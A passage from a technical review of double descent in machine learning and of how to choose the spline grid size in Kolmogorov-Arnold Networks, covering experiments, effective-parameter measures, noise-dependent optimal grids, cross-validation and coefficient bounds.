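They also reported double descent in decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions called leaves and predict a constant in each. They increased the number of leaves in a single tree until it fitted its training data, then averaged increasing numbers of such trees. Test error peaked where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Boosting, which adds small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, gave a similar curve when they first added trees to one boosted model and then averaged several such models.

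### Wider networks, longer training and more data

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the peak in the larger architectures that engineers were using in 2019, including ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections between layers. They varied its width from very narrow up to the standard 64 channels in the first layer, and trained each version for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. As width grew, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width where training error approached zero, and fell again.

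Adding label noise, altering the images during training and supplying more examples each moved the peak to wider networks. Effective model complexity explains all three shifts, whereas comparing P with N would explain only the third.

A network of fixed size can also cross the threshold during training. With 20% label noise, the test error of a wide ResNet18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues called this epoch-wise double descent, as opposed to the model-wise kind that appears as networks grow. For a medium-sized network that only just reached zero training error, test error followed a U-shaped curve over time, so stopping early was best. A network too small to reach zero training error kept improving. In one setting with 10% label noise, test error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, so stopping when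 it first rose would have produced a worse network.

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes two earlier explanations for the second descent. In linear models, it can occur when the labels are noisy and training learns some features faster than others. In convolutional networks, different layers may learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and the sum of two such curves can have two dips. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found, in a solvable model and in experiments, that epoch-wise double descent occurs only when label noise exceeds a critical amount. If the same holds for KANs, the extra training that came with each finer grid in Liu and colleagues' experiment is unlikely to have caused this kind of peak, because their outputs had no noise.

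More data can also make a network worse, as it can in linear regression. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English from either 4,000 or 18,000 samples. They measured test loss as perplexity, which is lower when the network gives the correct next word-piece a higher probability. The larger dataset generally gave a lower loss, but it gave a higher loss for some networks of intermediate size. More data lowers the whole curve of test loss against network size, but also moves its peak towards larger networks. A network well past the threshold for 4,000 samples may therefore be close to it for 18,000. They report that this happened without added label noise.

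For convolutional networks trained to completion on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of network sizes, so four times as many training images brought no improvement.

### How much of the peak survives without noise

Label noise made the peak easier to see, but some peaks appeared without it. The table lists where Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) updates the weights from small random batches, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

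| Data | Network and optimiser | Label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | none | yes | no |
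| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional, SGD | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | none | yes | no |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold instead of rising. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, test error peaked even with clean labels. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels showed a peak with Adam but not with SGD.

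Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause of double descent is a mismatch between the network and the data, as in Rocks and Mehta's noise-free regressions, and that label noise is just a convenient way to increase that mismatch. Splines suit Liu and colleagues' target very well, so their experiment is probably more like the CIFAR-10 case than the CIFAR-100 one.

Later experiments have also been mixed. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning, and that label noise strengthens it and moves it to larger networks. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the test error of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 peaked near the threshold. For a simpler network on MNIST, test accuracy kept rising, from 95.4% with 27,562 parameters,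 where the network first fitted every training digit, to 96.9% at the largest size. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) also used MNIST, with 2 to 10,000 hidden units, and found only the part of the curve beyond the threshold. Belkin and colleagues did find a peak on MNIST, at about 50 hidden units. The later MNIST studies may have missed a narrow peak between the widths they tested, and they also trained their networks differently.

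Early stopping removed most of the peaks in test error in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where test error still peaked as width grew. They chose the best stopping time for each network, which usually came before it had fitted all its training examples. More data then never made the result worse.

Regularisation can also remove the peak, but the strength of the penalty matters. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues showed that tuning it can flatten the curve for convolutional networks. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) found the same in a simpler random-features model with 512 training examples and 20% label noise. Test error peaked at P ≈ N without a penalty, and a ridge penalty of 0.01 removed the peak.

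An untuned weight-decay penalty may only move the double descent peak, not remove it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) after corrupting some of the answers. Double descent appeared with several activation functions and optimisers, and stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues also kept a ResNet18 at one size and varied only the weight decay, from 0 to 0.1, and the resulting curve looked much like the one from increasing network size. So a sweep over sizes with one fixed penalty can still have a peak, but at a different size than it would without the penalty.

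The jamming group's result on averaging also held for these networks. When the predictions of five ResNet18s for each image were combined by vote, the improvement over a single network was largest near the threshold.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the examples of double descent outside deep learning do not contradict the textbook U-shaped curve. They reanalysed Belkin and colleagues' experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression.

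Curth and colleagues start with Belkin and colleagues' tree experiments, where the horizontal axis is the total number of leaves. To the left of the peak, this total grows because a single tree gets more leaves, and to the right it grows because more trees are added. Curth and colleagues varied each separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves to each, error fell and sometimes rose again. When they fixed the number of leaves per tree and added trees, error fell and then levelled off. Neither curve had a second descent. They could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, at 50, 100 or 200 leaves. Boosting gave the same result.

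Linear regression seems to have only one way to grow, which is to add features. Curth and colleagues prove that it also has two. When P > N, the minimum-norm fit gives exactly the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

1. Find the N directions in feature space that the training examples span, without looking at the outputs.
2. Fit the outputs by ordinary least squares, with one coefficient for each direction.

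Beyond the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients stays at N. Adding features changes only the directions, and in the experiments it made them more useful.

This let Curth and colleagues separately control the number of directions in the fit and the number of extra features that help define them. With N = 10,000, they stopped adding directions at 5,000 and then added only extra features, which moved the start of the second descent to P = 5,000. By alternating between adding directions and adding extra features, they produced curves with several peaks, some well beyond P = N. A second descent could occur even in models that never fitted their training data exactly. They conclude that the interpolation threshold itself does not cause the second descent.

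With the ordinary minimum-norm solution, however, the peak stays at P = N, because the number of directions rises automatically with P until it reaches its maximum of N. The peak moves only if some directions are deliberately discarded, which is a form of regularisation. Liu and colleagues' grid sweep included no such step, because they added parameters only by refining the grid and kept the number of hidden nodes fixed.

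### Replotting the curve with effective parameters

The last step in Curth and colleagues' argument replaces the parameter count on the horizontal axis. In all three methods, the prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the training outputs, Σᵢ ŝᵢ(x)yᵢ. If the weights are spread over many examples, the prediction is smooth. If one example has nearly all the weight, the prediction follows that example's noise. They define the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs as

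N × the average of Σᵢ ŝᵢ(x)² over those inputs.

A method that averages the outputs of the k nearest training points gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number of parameters is N/k. For ordinary linear regression with P < N, the effective number on the training inputs equals P.

The effective number of parameters has to be computed separately for training and test inputs. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the prediction at each training input is that example's own output. The effective number on training inputs therefore stays at N however large the model becomes, while the number on test inputs can fall.

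The earlier formulas show by how much. Noise of variance σ² in the outputs adds σ²Σᵢ ŝᵢ(x)² to the variance of the prediction at x. The effective number on test inputs is therefore N times the noise term in the earlier tables, where that term was in multiples of σ². For N = 100 and the same signal as before, this gives:

| P | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, test inputs | Squared test error beyond σ², in multiples of σ² |
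|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9.0 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 3.7 |

On this measure, the model with 1,000 parameters is the simplest in the table and the two nearest the threshold are the most complex. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on test inputs, the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve, forming U shapes.

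In the table, the models with 50 and 200 parameters both have 100 effective parameters, but the larger model has three times the error because of its bias. The models' errors therefore do not all lie on a single U-shaped curve, so Curth and colleagues draw a family of curves, one for each number of trees or extra features.

Their measure is also limited as an explanation. It is proportional to the variance that noise causes, so a model with a high effective number has high variance by definition. The new plot supports their main claim by showing that the peak is ordinary overfitting. However, an engineer cannot use it to predict which model size will overfit, and the peak will still appear when error is plotted against P.

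The measure may be more useful for choosing between models that all have zero training error, because it needs no test labels. Curth and colleagues give one example with boosting, which they call anecdotal. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* reports stronger evidence for a similar idea. Beyond the threshold, its label-free score had rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 with test error and picked the best width in five of six cases.

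### Effective parameters in trained networks

Curth and colleagues left neural networks out of their 2023 analysis because a network's prediction is not obviously a weighted sum of training outputs. A year later, in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, the same three researchers found a way to write it as one. They follow a network through training and use a linear formula to approximate how each small update changes its predictions. With squared error, each change is then a weighted sum of the differences between the training outputs and the network's current predictions. Adding up these changes gives a weight for every training output, plus a part that comes from the random starting parameters.

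They applied this to networks with one hidden layer that learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Squared test error showed double descent as the networks got wider. The effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images, but on the test images it fell once the networks were past the threshold. Wider networks therefore fitted the training images more closely and still made smoother predictions on new ones, as in the regression table.

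This is good evidence that networks and linear models share the pattern, at least in small networks. The approximation is accurate only when the updates are small, and the experiment used a single output and squared error. The weights also depend on the training labels, because the labels affect how the network's features change, so the exact link between effective parameters and noise variance no longer holds.

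### Old, ordinary and rare in practice?

Two papers from 2025 question how much attention double descent deserves. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that double descent is neither new nor specific to neural networks. He traces it to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model. The early work on linear classifiers supports both claims.

Wilson also offers an explanation. Among the parameter settings that fit the training data, some are "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly affect the fit. As a network grows, flat settings take up more of the space, so training is more likely to find one, and they tend to correspond to simpler functions. To measure flatness he uses effective dimensionality,

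Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α),

where the λs are the curvatures of the training objective in different directions and α is a constant. Directions with λ much larger than α count as almost 1, and nearly flat directions count as almost 0. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality rose until the network could fit the data and then fell along with the test loss.

Curth and colleagues had already objected that effective dimensionality does not fall beyond P = N in linear regression. They are right for independent features with variance 1. The nonzero λs are the squared singular values, which grow with P, so every term approaches 1 and the sum approaches N. Wilson reports that effective dimensionality does fall in his linear example, where the features are noisy copies of the target. Whether this measure follows the second descent therefore depends on the features, which makes it a less general explanation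 than Wilson suggests.

Wilson is more convincing on why large models need not overfit. A penalty can let a model use complicated functions while still favouring simple ones. He fitted polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the power of x, so the fit used high powers only when the data required them. On three test problems and at every sample size, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 and a polynomial of degree 2.

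He connects this to a standard bound on test error. For misclassification rates, if a fitted model has a description b bits long, then with probability 1 − δ its test error exceeds its training error by at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

The parameter count P does not appear in the bound, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. But it must compress severely. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points requires a description no longer than about 1,400 bits. More refined versions of the bound are less demanding, and Wilson cites one that guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. Bounds of this kind limit how large the error can be, but they do not predict whether or where it will peak.

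Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, count double descent among the "edge cases" that researchers study heavily but practitioners seldom meet. They argue that ordinary training includes regularisation, such as early stopping, that usually removes the peak. They add that the large studies of how error changes with size, in language models and image transformers, generally do not show a peak.

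They also warn that curves are easy to explain after the fact. As a parody, they rounded the parameters of some networks, counted how many were prime numbers, and found that the count followed test performance through double descent and grokking (a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data). An explanation should therefore predict something beyond the curve that prompted it. They still consider double descent a useful test for general theories and credit it with prompting new measures of complexity.

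Their first reason agrees with most of the experiments above, except the CIFAR-100 case, where the peak persisted despite early stopping. Their second reason is weaker evidence about the threshold. Wilson notes that large language models often have fewer parameters than training examples. A model that never comes close to fitting its training data provides no evidence of what happens when it does, although repeating the training data can change this.

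Neither argument is much reassurance to someone refining a spline grid. Scientific datasets often have only hundreds or thousands of examples, and Liu and colleagues' sweep increased P far past N without early stopping. A peak can appear under those conditions if the target has enough structure that the splines cannot represent.

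## Where the best grid size lies

With noisy data, test error is lowest on a grid with far fewer parameters (P) than examples (N), and the gap widens as N grows. With clean data, the lowest error may come just below P = N. The conjecture that the best grid has P = N is therefore plausible for noise-free samples like those of Liu and colleagues, but following it would give much too fine a grid for most real measurements.

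### Balancing approximation error against noise

Let r be the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of derivatives its one-variable functions have. On a grid of G intervals, the squared approximation error is about A·G^(−2r), where A depends on the target. A network with B connections has about BG coefficients. While P is much smaller than N, fitting them to noisy outputs adds an estimation error of about σ²BG/N. The squared test error beyond σ² is the sum of the two:

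A·G^(−2r) + σ²BG/N.

Refining the grid helps until an extra interval adds as much error through noise as it removes through better approximation. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives

G = (2rAN / (σ²B))^(1/(2r+1)).

The best G therefore grows as N^(1/(2r+1)), much more slowly than N. For the step functions in the first worked example, r = 1, A = 1/12, B = 1 and σ = 0.1. With 1,000 examples the formula gives G ≈ 26, and the best grid size in that example's table was 25. With a million examples it gives G ≈ 255, so P falls from 2.6% of N to 0.03%.

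The smoother the target, the more slowly the grid should grow as examples are added. To justify doubling G, you need 32 times as many examples when r = 2 and 512 times as many when r = 4. Smoothness beyond r = 4 doesn't help cubic splines further, because their error falls no faster than G⁻⁴.

### A rate theorem for KANs

The noise term in this derivation comes from linear regression, but Liu, Chatzi and Lai proved that KANs with one hidden layer follow nearly the same rule. In their networks, each hidden node adds or multiplies one spline per input, and an outer spline transforms the result. They assume that the target has this form, that the inputs cover the whole domain without extreme clustering, and that the noise is independent across examples. They also assume that training finds the best fit among splines of bounded size and slope.

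If the number of knots is of order (N/log N)^(1/(2r+1)), the expected squared error is then at most a constant times

(log N / N)^(2r/(2r+1)).

No method can guarantee an error of lower order than N^(−2r/(2r+1)) for every target of this kind, so the KAN is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. The factor comes from the proof, which has to bound the error over the whole family of networks at once because a KAN is not linear in its coefficients. If the outer functions are fixed, the model becomes linear and the logarithmic factor disappears.

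Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, bound a KAN's test error by the size of its coefficients and the steepness of its learned functions. For a given learned function, the bound grows roughly as G². The number of basis functions enters directly only through a logarithm, but B-splines get steeper in proportion to G, and the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes for a given curve also grows with G. In their experiments, the bound's complexity measure closely tracked the gap between test and training loss during training, but the networks had a fixed shape, so the experiments did not test the choice of grid.

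### How the best grid grew in practice

The rate theorem leaves out the constants, so it can't give the best G for a particular dataset. Liu, Chatzi and Lai measured the best G for a target with five inputs and smoothness r = 2, built from sine waves whose amplitudes shrink at the rate that gives this smoothness. They scaled the target to variance 1, added noise with σ = 0.05, and fitted a KAN with one hidden node and up to 40 interior knots per spline (k interior knots give G = k + 1). They measured squared error against the noise-free target at 20,000 fresh points.

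Error was U-shaped in the number of knots at every sample size, but the curve was jagged because evenly spaced knots line up with the target's features only at some counts. On a separate target with a kink at its midpoint, odd numbers of knots gave about half the approximation error of neighbouring even numbers, because they put a knot on the kink. To locate the minimum despite the jaggedness, Liu, Chatzi and Lai fitted a parabola to the logarithm of the error around it.

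The network has six splines, five inner and one outer, with k + 4 coefficients each, so it has P = 6(k + 4) parameters. The table gives the parameter count for each of the best knot counts.

| N | Best number of knots | P at the best | P as a share of N | Knots needed for P = N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.6 | 70 | 17% | 63 |
| 51,200 | 22.7 | 160 | 0.3% | about 8,500 |

With 128 times as much data, the best number of knots only tripled. It grew as N^0.23 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.21 to 0.31), slightly faster than the predicted N^0.2. If the best grid always had P = N, as conjectured, the number of knots would have grown about 136-fold, so the conjecture fails by a wide margin on these noisy data.

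The largest network in this test had 264 parameters, so none of the fits reached P = N. The experiment cannot rule out a second descent beyond the threshold.

### Why too coarse usually costs more than too fine

The balance formula also gives how much the error increases when the grid is coarser or finer than the best one. With r = 2, a grid half as fine as the best has 3.6 times the minimum error, while one twice as fine has only 1.6 times, because approximation error rises with the fourth power of the interval width and noise error rises only in proportion to G.

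The measurements are consistent with this. As N grew, the U-shaped error curve flattened on the fine-grid side, and using too few knots still raised the error more than using too many. For their other experiments, Liu, Chatzi and Lai used 3(N/log N)^(1/5) knots, but the best number was up to 1.54 times larger. At N = 25,600, this shortfall raised the squared error by half.

This asymmetry holds only when P is well below N. Closer to the threshold, the noise error in linear regression theory is σ²P/(N − P) instead of σ²P/N. With 40 knots and 400 examples, the noise error is 1.9σ² instead of 0.7σ².

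The asymmetry also depends on limiting the coefficients. An unrestricted least-squares fit can give enormous coefficients to outer B-splines with few or no examples under them. When Liu, Chatzi and Lai refitted their network without the limits, using 400 examples and 26 knots (180 parameters), the squared error rose by a median factor of 18. In a KAN trained without such limits, a grid that is too fine could do more harm than one that is too coarse.

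### Clean data: a minimum just below the peak

If σ is zero, the balance formula puts no limit on G, so the limit has to come from the threshold. In Rocks and Mehta's noise-free regressions, test error below the threshold was the squared approximation error multiplied by N/(N − P).

An illustrative calculation shows where this would put the best grid. For cubic splines and a smooth target, squared approximation error falls as P⁻⁸, so suppose that

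squared test error ∝ P⁻⁸ · N/(N − P).

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 8/P = 1/(N − P), so P = 8N/9. With 1,000 examples, P is about 889, which gives G ≈ 59 using Liu and colleagues' count of 15 parameters per interval. They observed a minimum at G ≈ 50 and predicted one at G = 67.

| G | P = 15G | Squared error relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 940 |
| 40 | 600 | 6.4 |
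| 50 | 750 | 1.7 |
| 59 | 885 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 960 | 1.5 |
| 66 | 990 | 4.7 |

The formula gives an infinite error at P = N, so the minimum and the peak are only about eight intervals apart, and a schedule of 20, 50 and 100 would miss both. Test error can be lowest very near the threshold, as Liu and colleagues conjectured, and still peak at the threshold, as double-descent theory predicts. The result hardly depends on the exact rate. If squared error falls as P⁻⁶, which matches the G⁻³ rate Liu and colleagues measured for RMSE, the minimum moves only to G ≈ 57.

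Xu and Hsu (2019) proved in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression* that this pattern holds in a linear model. Their model adds Gaussian features in order of decreasing variance. Without noise, error below the threshold is the total variance of the omitted features multiplied by N/(N − P), and it has a single minimum. With 300 examples and 1,000 features whose variances fall as 1/j², their formula gives a minimum at 163 features. The minimum moves closer to N when the variances fall more steeply. If the omitted variance falls as P⁻⁸ and there are far more features than examples, the minimum is at 8N/9.

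They also proved that, without noise, using every feature gives a lower error than any model below the threshold. In the example with 1,000 features, the error is 46% lower. Splines may not benefit in the same way, because refining a grid does not add features of smaller variance.

The calculation is only a heuristic for splines, since B-splines are local and not random, and the magnification near P = N depends on where the examples fall. Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2011) note in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* that a fit to randomly placed points can be inaccurate when P is too close to N, even without noise. *Randomized least-squares with minimal oversampling and interpolation in general spaces* (2023) reports that better sampling reduces the problem, with suitable points and weights giving nearly the best possible expected error once N exceeds P by a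 constant factor.

The calculation also assumes that training finds the best fit, but the [2,5,1] network's training error was still falling after P passed N. Some evidence suggests that the factor N/(N − P) applies to KANs with a hidden layer. When Liu, Chatzi and Lai varied the number of inputs and the noise, σ²P/N was too low for their least favourable case, where P was 58% of N. They replaced it with σ²P/(N − P), which, together with the measured approximation error, reproduced most of the changes in how fast test error fell with N. None of those fits was close to the threshold.

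### How noise moves the optimum

Noise and approximation error can go into one formula. If a(P) is the squared approximation error and falls as P⁻⁸, total squared test error is (a(P) + σ²) · N/(N − P), and its minimum is where

P = 8N / (9 + σ²/a(P)).

Without noise, the best P is 8N/9. If the noise variance is 100 times the squared approximation error at the best grid, the best P is only 7% of N. When noise dominates, the best P grows as N^(1/9), which is the earlier rule for r = 4.

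The next table applies this to a [2,5,1] network with 1,000 examples. The approximation RMSE is assumed to fall as G⁻⁴ and to be 0.0004 at G = 10, which is close to the test error in the earlier pykan tutorial run. The parameter count includes all 15(G + 3) coefficients, which moves the noise-free optimum from G = 59 to G = 57.

| Noise σ | Best G | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 900 |
| 0.000001 | 48 | 765 |
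| 0.00001 | 32 | 525 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 345 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 105 |

The target's outputs range from about 0.4 to 7.4, so σ = 0.01 is an error of less than 0.2% of the range, which is better than many instruments achieve. Even this small error moves the best grid from 57 intervals to 7. A different approximation rate would change the numbers but not the trend. The best grid can be near P = N only if the outputs are almost exact, such as values from a formula or an accurate simulation.

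In the exact formula for linear regression, the best model size also shrinks as noise increases. In Belkin and colleagues' example with 40 training examples and the most useful features first, the best model had about 14 features at a noise variance of 0.04. Their formula gives 22 features without noise and 4 at a noise variance of 1.

Noise can also remove the advantage of very large models. Xu and Hsu found that when the variances fall faster than 1/j, models beyond the threshold have the lowest error only if there is no noise. If noise dominates the error, the best model uses almost no features.

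A rule that depends only on N and r ignores the noise level. Liu, Chatzi and Lai raised σ from 0.05 to 0.5 while keeping the same rule for the number of knots. At N = 400, approximation's share of the error fell from a quarter to almost nothing, which suggests the grid was now finer than necessary. When r = 2, the balance formula gives a grid 2.5 times coarser for a tenfold increase in σ.

### Choosing the grid by cross-validation

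In practice the smoothness, the noise level and the constant A are unknown, but cross-validation can choose a grid size without them. Liu, Chatzi and Lai tested three-fold cross-validation, which holds out a third of the examples at a time instead of a single one, and chose the grid with the lowest average error.

On the same five-input target at four sample sizes, cross-validation was never more than 24% worse than the rule that uses the true value of r, and it was 31% better at the largest N. It can beat the rule because knowing r does not give the constant, and the rule's grids were too coarse. The number of knots it selected clearly grew with the amount of data, from 5 to 16. The growth was roughly N^0.27, but four sample sizes are too few to estimate the exponent precisely.

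Liu, Chatzi and Lai also proved that a related method achieves the rate in their theorem even when r is unknown, provided r is at most 4 for cubic splines. The method tries knot counts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds a penalty proportional to σ²P log N/N to the training error. The penalty requires an estimate of σ², and the proof does not cover cross-validation.

When several grids have nearly the same error, the choice may depend on computation time. Karia and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, a solver took longer to optimise over a trained KAN as its grid got finer. In their Rosenbrock tests, error hardly changed over most of the range, so a coarse grid would have saved time with almost no loss of accuracy.

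Cross-validation can choose too coarse a grid near the threshold, because each fit uses only some of the examples. The effect is small with noisy data, where training on two thirds of the examples makes the best grid only about 8% coarser when r = 2. But with 1,000 clean examples, each three-fold fit has 667 examples, which moves the threshold from G ≈ 67 to 44. By the P⁻⁸ calculation, cross-validation would then choose G ≈ 40, where the final network's squared error is about six times its minimum. With ten folds, each fit has 900 examples, so cross-validation would choose G ≈ 53, where the squared error is only 1.3 times the minimum.

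## Beyond the threshold: what very fine grids do, and what keeps them stable

Refining a spline grid far past P = N does not by itself bring test error back down. On such a grid, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every example, and test error depends on which set training produces. In linear regression, the set with the smallest coefficients produced the second descent. With B-splines, choosing the smallest coefficients barely helps, because each B-spline covers only a small piece of the range. An exact fit with little curvature, or one that starts from a coarser grid, can stay accurate however fine the grid is.

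### Ten examples and a thousand cells

Suppose the step functions from the first worked example, with f(x) = x between 0 and 1 and noise of σ = 0.1, are fitted to only 10 evenly spaced examples on a grid of 1,000 cells. At most 10 cells contain an example. The data determine the constants in those cells but not in the other 990. The minimum-norm solution sets the undetermined constants to zero, since any other value would add to the sum of their squares. The fitted function is therefore zero on at least 99% of the range, with ten narrow spikes that reach the examples.

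When each example has a cell to itself, the squared test error beyond σ² is roughly

σ² · N/G + m · (1 − N/G),

where m is the average of f(x)² over the range. The first term is the noise in the occupied cells, and the second is the error from predicting zero everywhere else. The bias has the same form as it did for independent random features. But those features had a high peak at P = N for the error to fall from, and evenly spaced step functions don't magnify noise, so they have no such peak. Past the threshold, the error simply rises with G whenever the signal is stronger than the noise (m > σ²). Here it goes from 0.011 at G = 10 to 0.33 at G = 1,000, about four times the error of fitting one constant to the whole range.

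Smoother splines do only slightly better. A cubic B-spline spans four intervals, so four of these splines are nonzero at each example, and together they cover the example's own interval and three on either side. Ten examples can therefore influence at most 70 of the 1,000 intervals.

Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution only if the coefficients start at zero. If they start at random values, any coefficient whose B-spline covers no training example keeps its initial value. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller (2025), in *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, illustrate this by fitting a piecewise linear function with 40 intervals to five points on a parabola. At most ten of the 41 coefficients affect the fit at those points. The trained curve passes through all five points but is badly wrong between them. An ordinary penalty on squared coefficients doesn't help, because it only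 pulls the unused coefficients to zero.

### Choosing the smoothest exact fit

The unused coefficients need a rule that relates them to their neighbours, such as one based on second differences. For three neighbouring coefficients, the second difference is c₁ − 2c₂ + c₃, which is zero when they lie on a straight line. We can choose the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared second differences. Empty cells then continue the trend of the cells around them. As the grid gets finer, the test error of this fit levels off instead of climbing, and the fit approaches the natural cubic spline through the examples, the interpolating curve with the least total bending.

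The table compares the two rules for the ten examples. The values are squared test errors beyond σ².

| G | Smallest coefficients | Smallest second differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.010 |

At G = 5 and G = 10 the best fit is unique, so the rules give the same fit. The results in the right-hand column look better with a straight target than they would with a curved one, because a line has no curvature to lose. Curvature in the target would leave some bias, but that bias would not keep growing with G.

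The fall from 0.011 to 0.010 is tiny because evenly spaced examples barely magnify the noise. Badly placed examples give a large second descent. In the earlier case with triangular B-splines on three intervals and examples at 0.1, 0.2, 0.34 and 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the third output moved the curve at x = 2/3 by 0.5. The same error moves the natural cubic spline through those four examples by only 0.013 there.

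In *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, James and colleagues fit natural splines with increasing numbers of basis functions to 20 noisy examples. Test error peaks at 20 basis functions, falls again and eventually rises once more. Beyond the threshold they use the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, so a second descent on splines does not strictly require a curvature rule. But the result depends on the basis, since writing the same splines in a different basis changes which exact fit has the smallest coefficients.

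### Sweeps on trained networks

In Liu and colleagues' original KAN experiment, the test error curve was U-shaped, with no second descent, even though the experiment went far enough past P = N for one to appear. At G = 1,000, the network had 15 coefficients per example.

Pozdnyakov and Schwaller varied the grid of a FastKAN, a KAN that uses Gaussian bumps in place of B-splines, on CIFAR-10. With 3,072 inputs and 256 hidden nodes, even one coefficient per connection gives almost 800,000 parameters for only 50,000 training images, so by parameter count every grid they tried was beyond the threshold. Accuracy fell on very fine grids. After 1,000 passes through the data, the network with the finest grid, 200 bumps per function, was less accurate than an ordinary MLP of the same shape. After 10,000 passes, the drop in accuracy was smaller but still visible. Longer training would normally make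 overfitting worse, so the drop was probably due at least partly to unfinished training.

Pozdnyakov and Schwaller also ran an experiment that ruled out overfitting. They used their own design, the lookup KAN, which replaces one-variable functions with functions of two variables. Each function has a G-by-G grid, and the program evaluates it by looking up the four coefficients around the input. The target was a fixed random network with 32 inputs, which supplied new examples at every training step, so there was no finite training set to overfit. Squared error was still lowest at G = 12 and rose on finer grids. They had expected it to keep falling, and they suspect that very fine grids are hard to train. A U-shaped error curve over grid size therefore doesn't prove overfitting.

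### Empty cells and huge coefficients

Parts of a hidden spline's grid often contain very few inputs. Suppose only one example lies under a cubic B-spline, a tenth of a grid interval inside its edge, and other examples fix the neighbouring coefficients. The B-spline's height at that example is 0.1³/6, or about 0.00017. Correcting an output error of 0.01 there requires changing the coefficient by about 60, which shifts the curve by about 40 at the B-spline's centre.

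Liu, Chatzi and Lai's program limits the coefficients of the outer splines to a bound between 5.7 and 9.9, depending on the data. When a least-squares solution exceeds the bound, the program repeatedly raises a ridge penalty tenfold until the coefficients fall within it. At the knot counts they recommend on theoretical grounds, 676 of 1,120 solves exceeded the bound. Without the bound, the largest coefficients reached 376 for a target built from sums, 972 for a target with one input and 7,680 for a target built from products.

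These coefficients did surprisingly little harm. Across 63 pairs of fits with and without the bounds, the median ratio of squared test errors was 1.00, and the worst was 5.3. Perhaps the B-splines with inflated coefficients lay where inputs seldom fall, so few test examples landed on them either. But when the grid was deliberately made too fine, with 26 knots and 400 examples, removing the bounds multiplied the error by a median of 18 for the sum target, as reported earlier, and by 6 for the product target, even though the product network had only 90 parameters.

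Training error was a fairly good indicator of high test error in those runs, with one exception. In one run on the sum target, the unbounded fit had the lower training error (0.017 against 0.049) but 18 times the test error. In the other five runs, both its training error and its test error were higher. Its training error was higher because the equations were so close to singular that the solver solved them inaccurately.

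The final coefficients are a poor guide to whether the bound mattered. Raising the ridge penalty in factors of ten overshoots, so the fitted values end up well inside the bound even when it took effect. Liu, Chatzi and Lai admit that they first concluded the bound never mattered. They recommend counting the solves in which the bound takes effect.

### Why the standard KAN penalty allows oscillation

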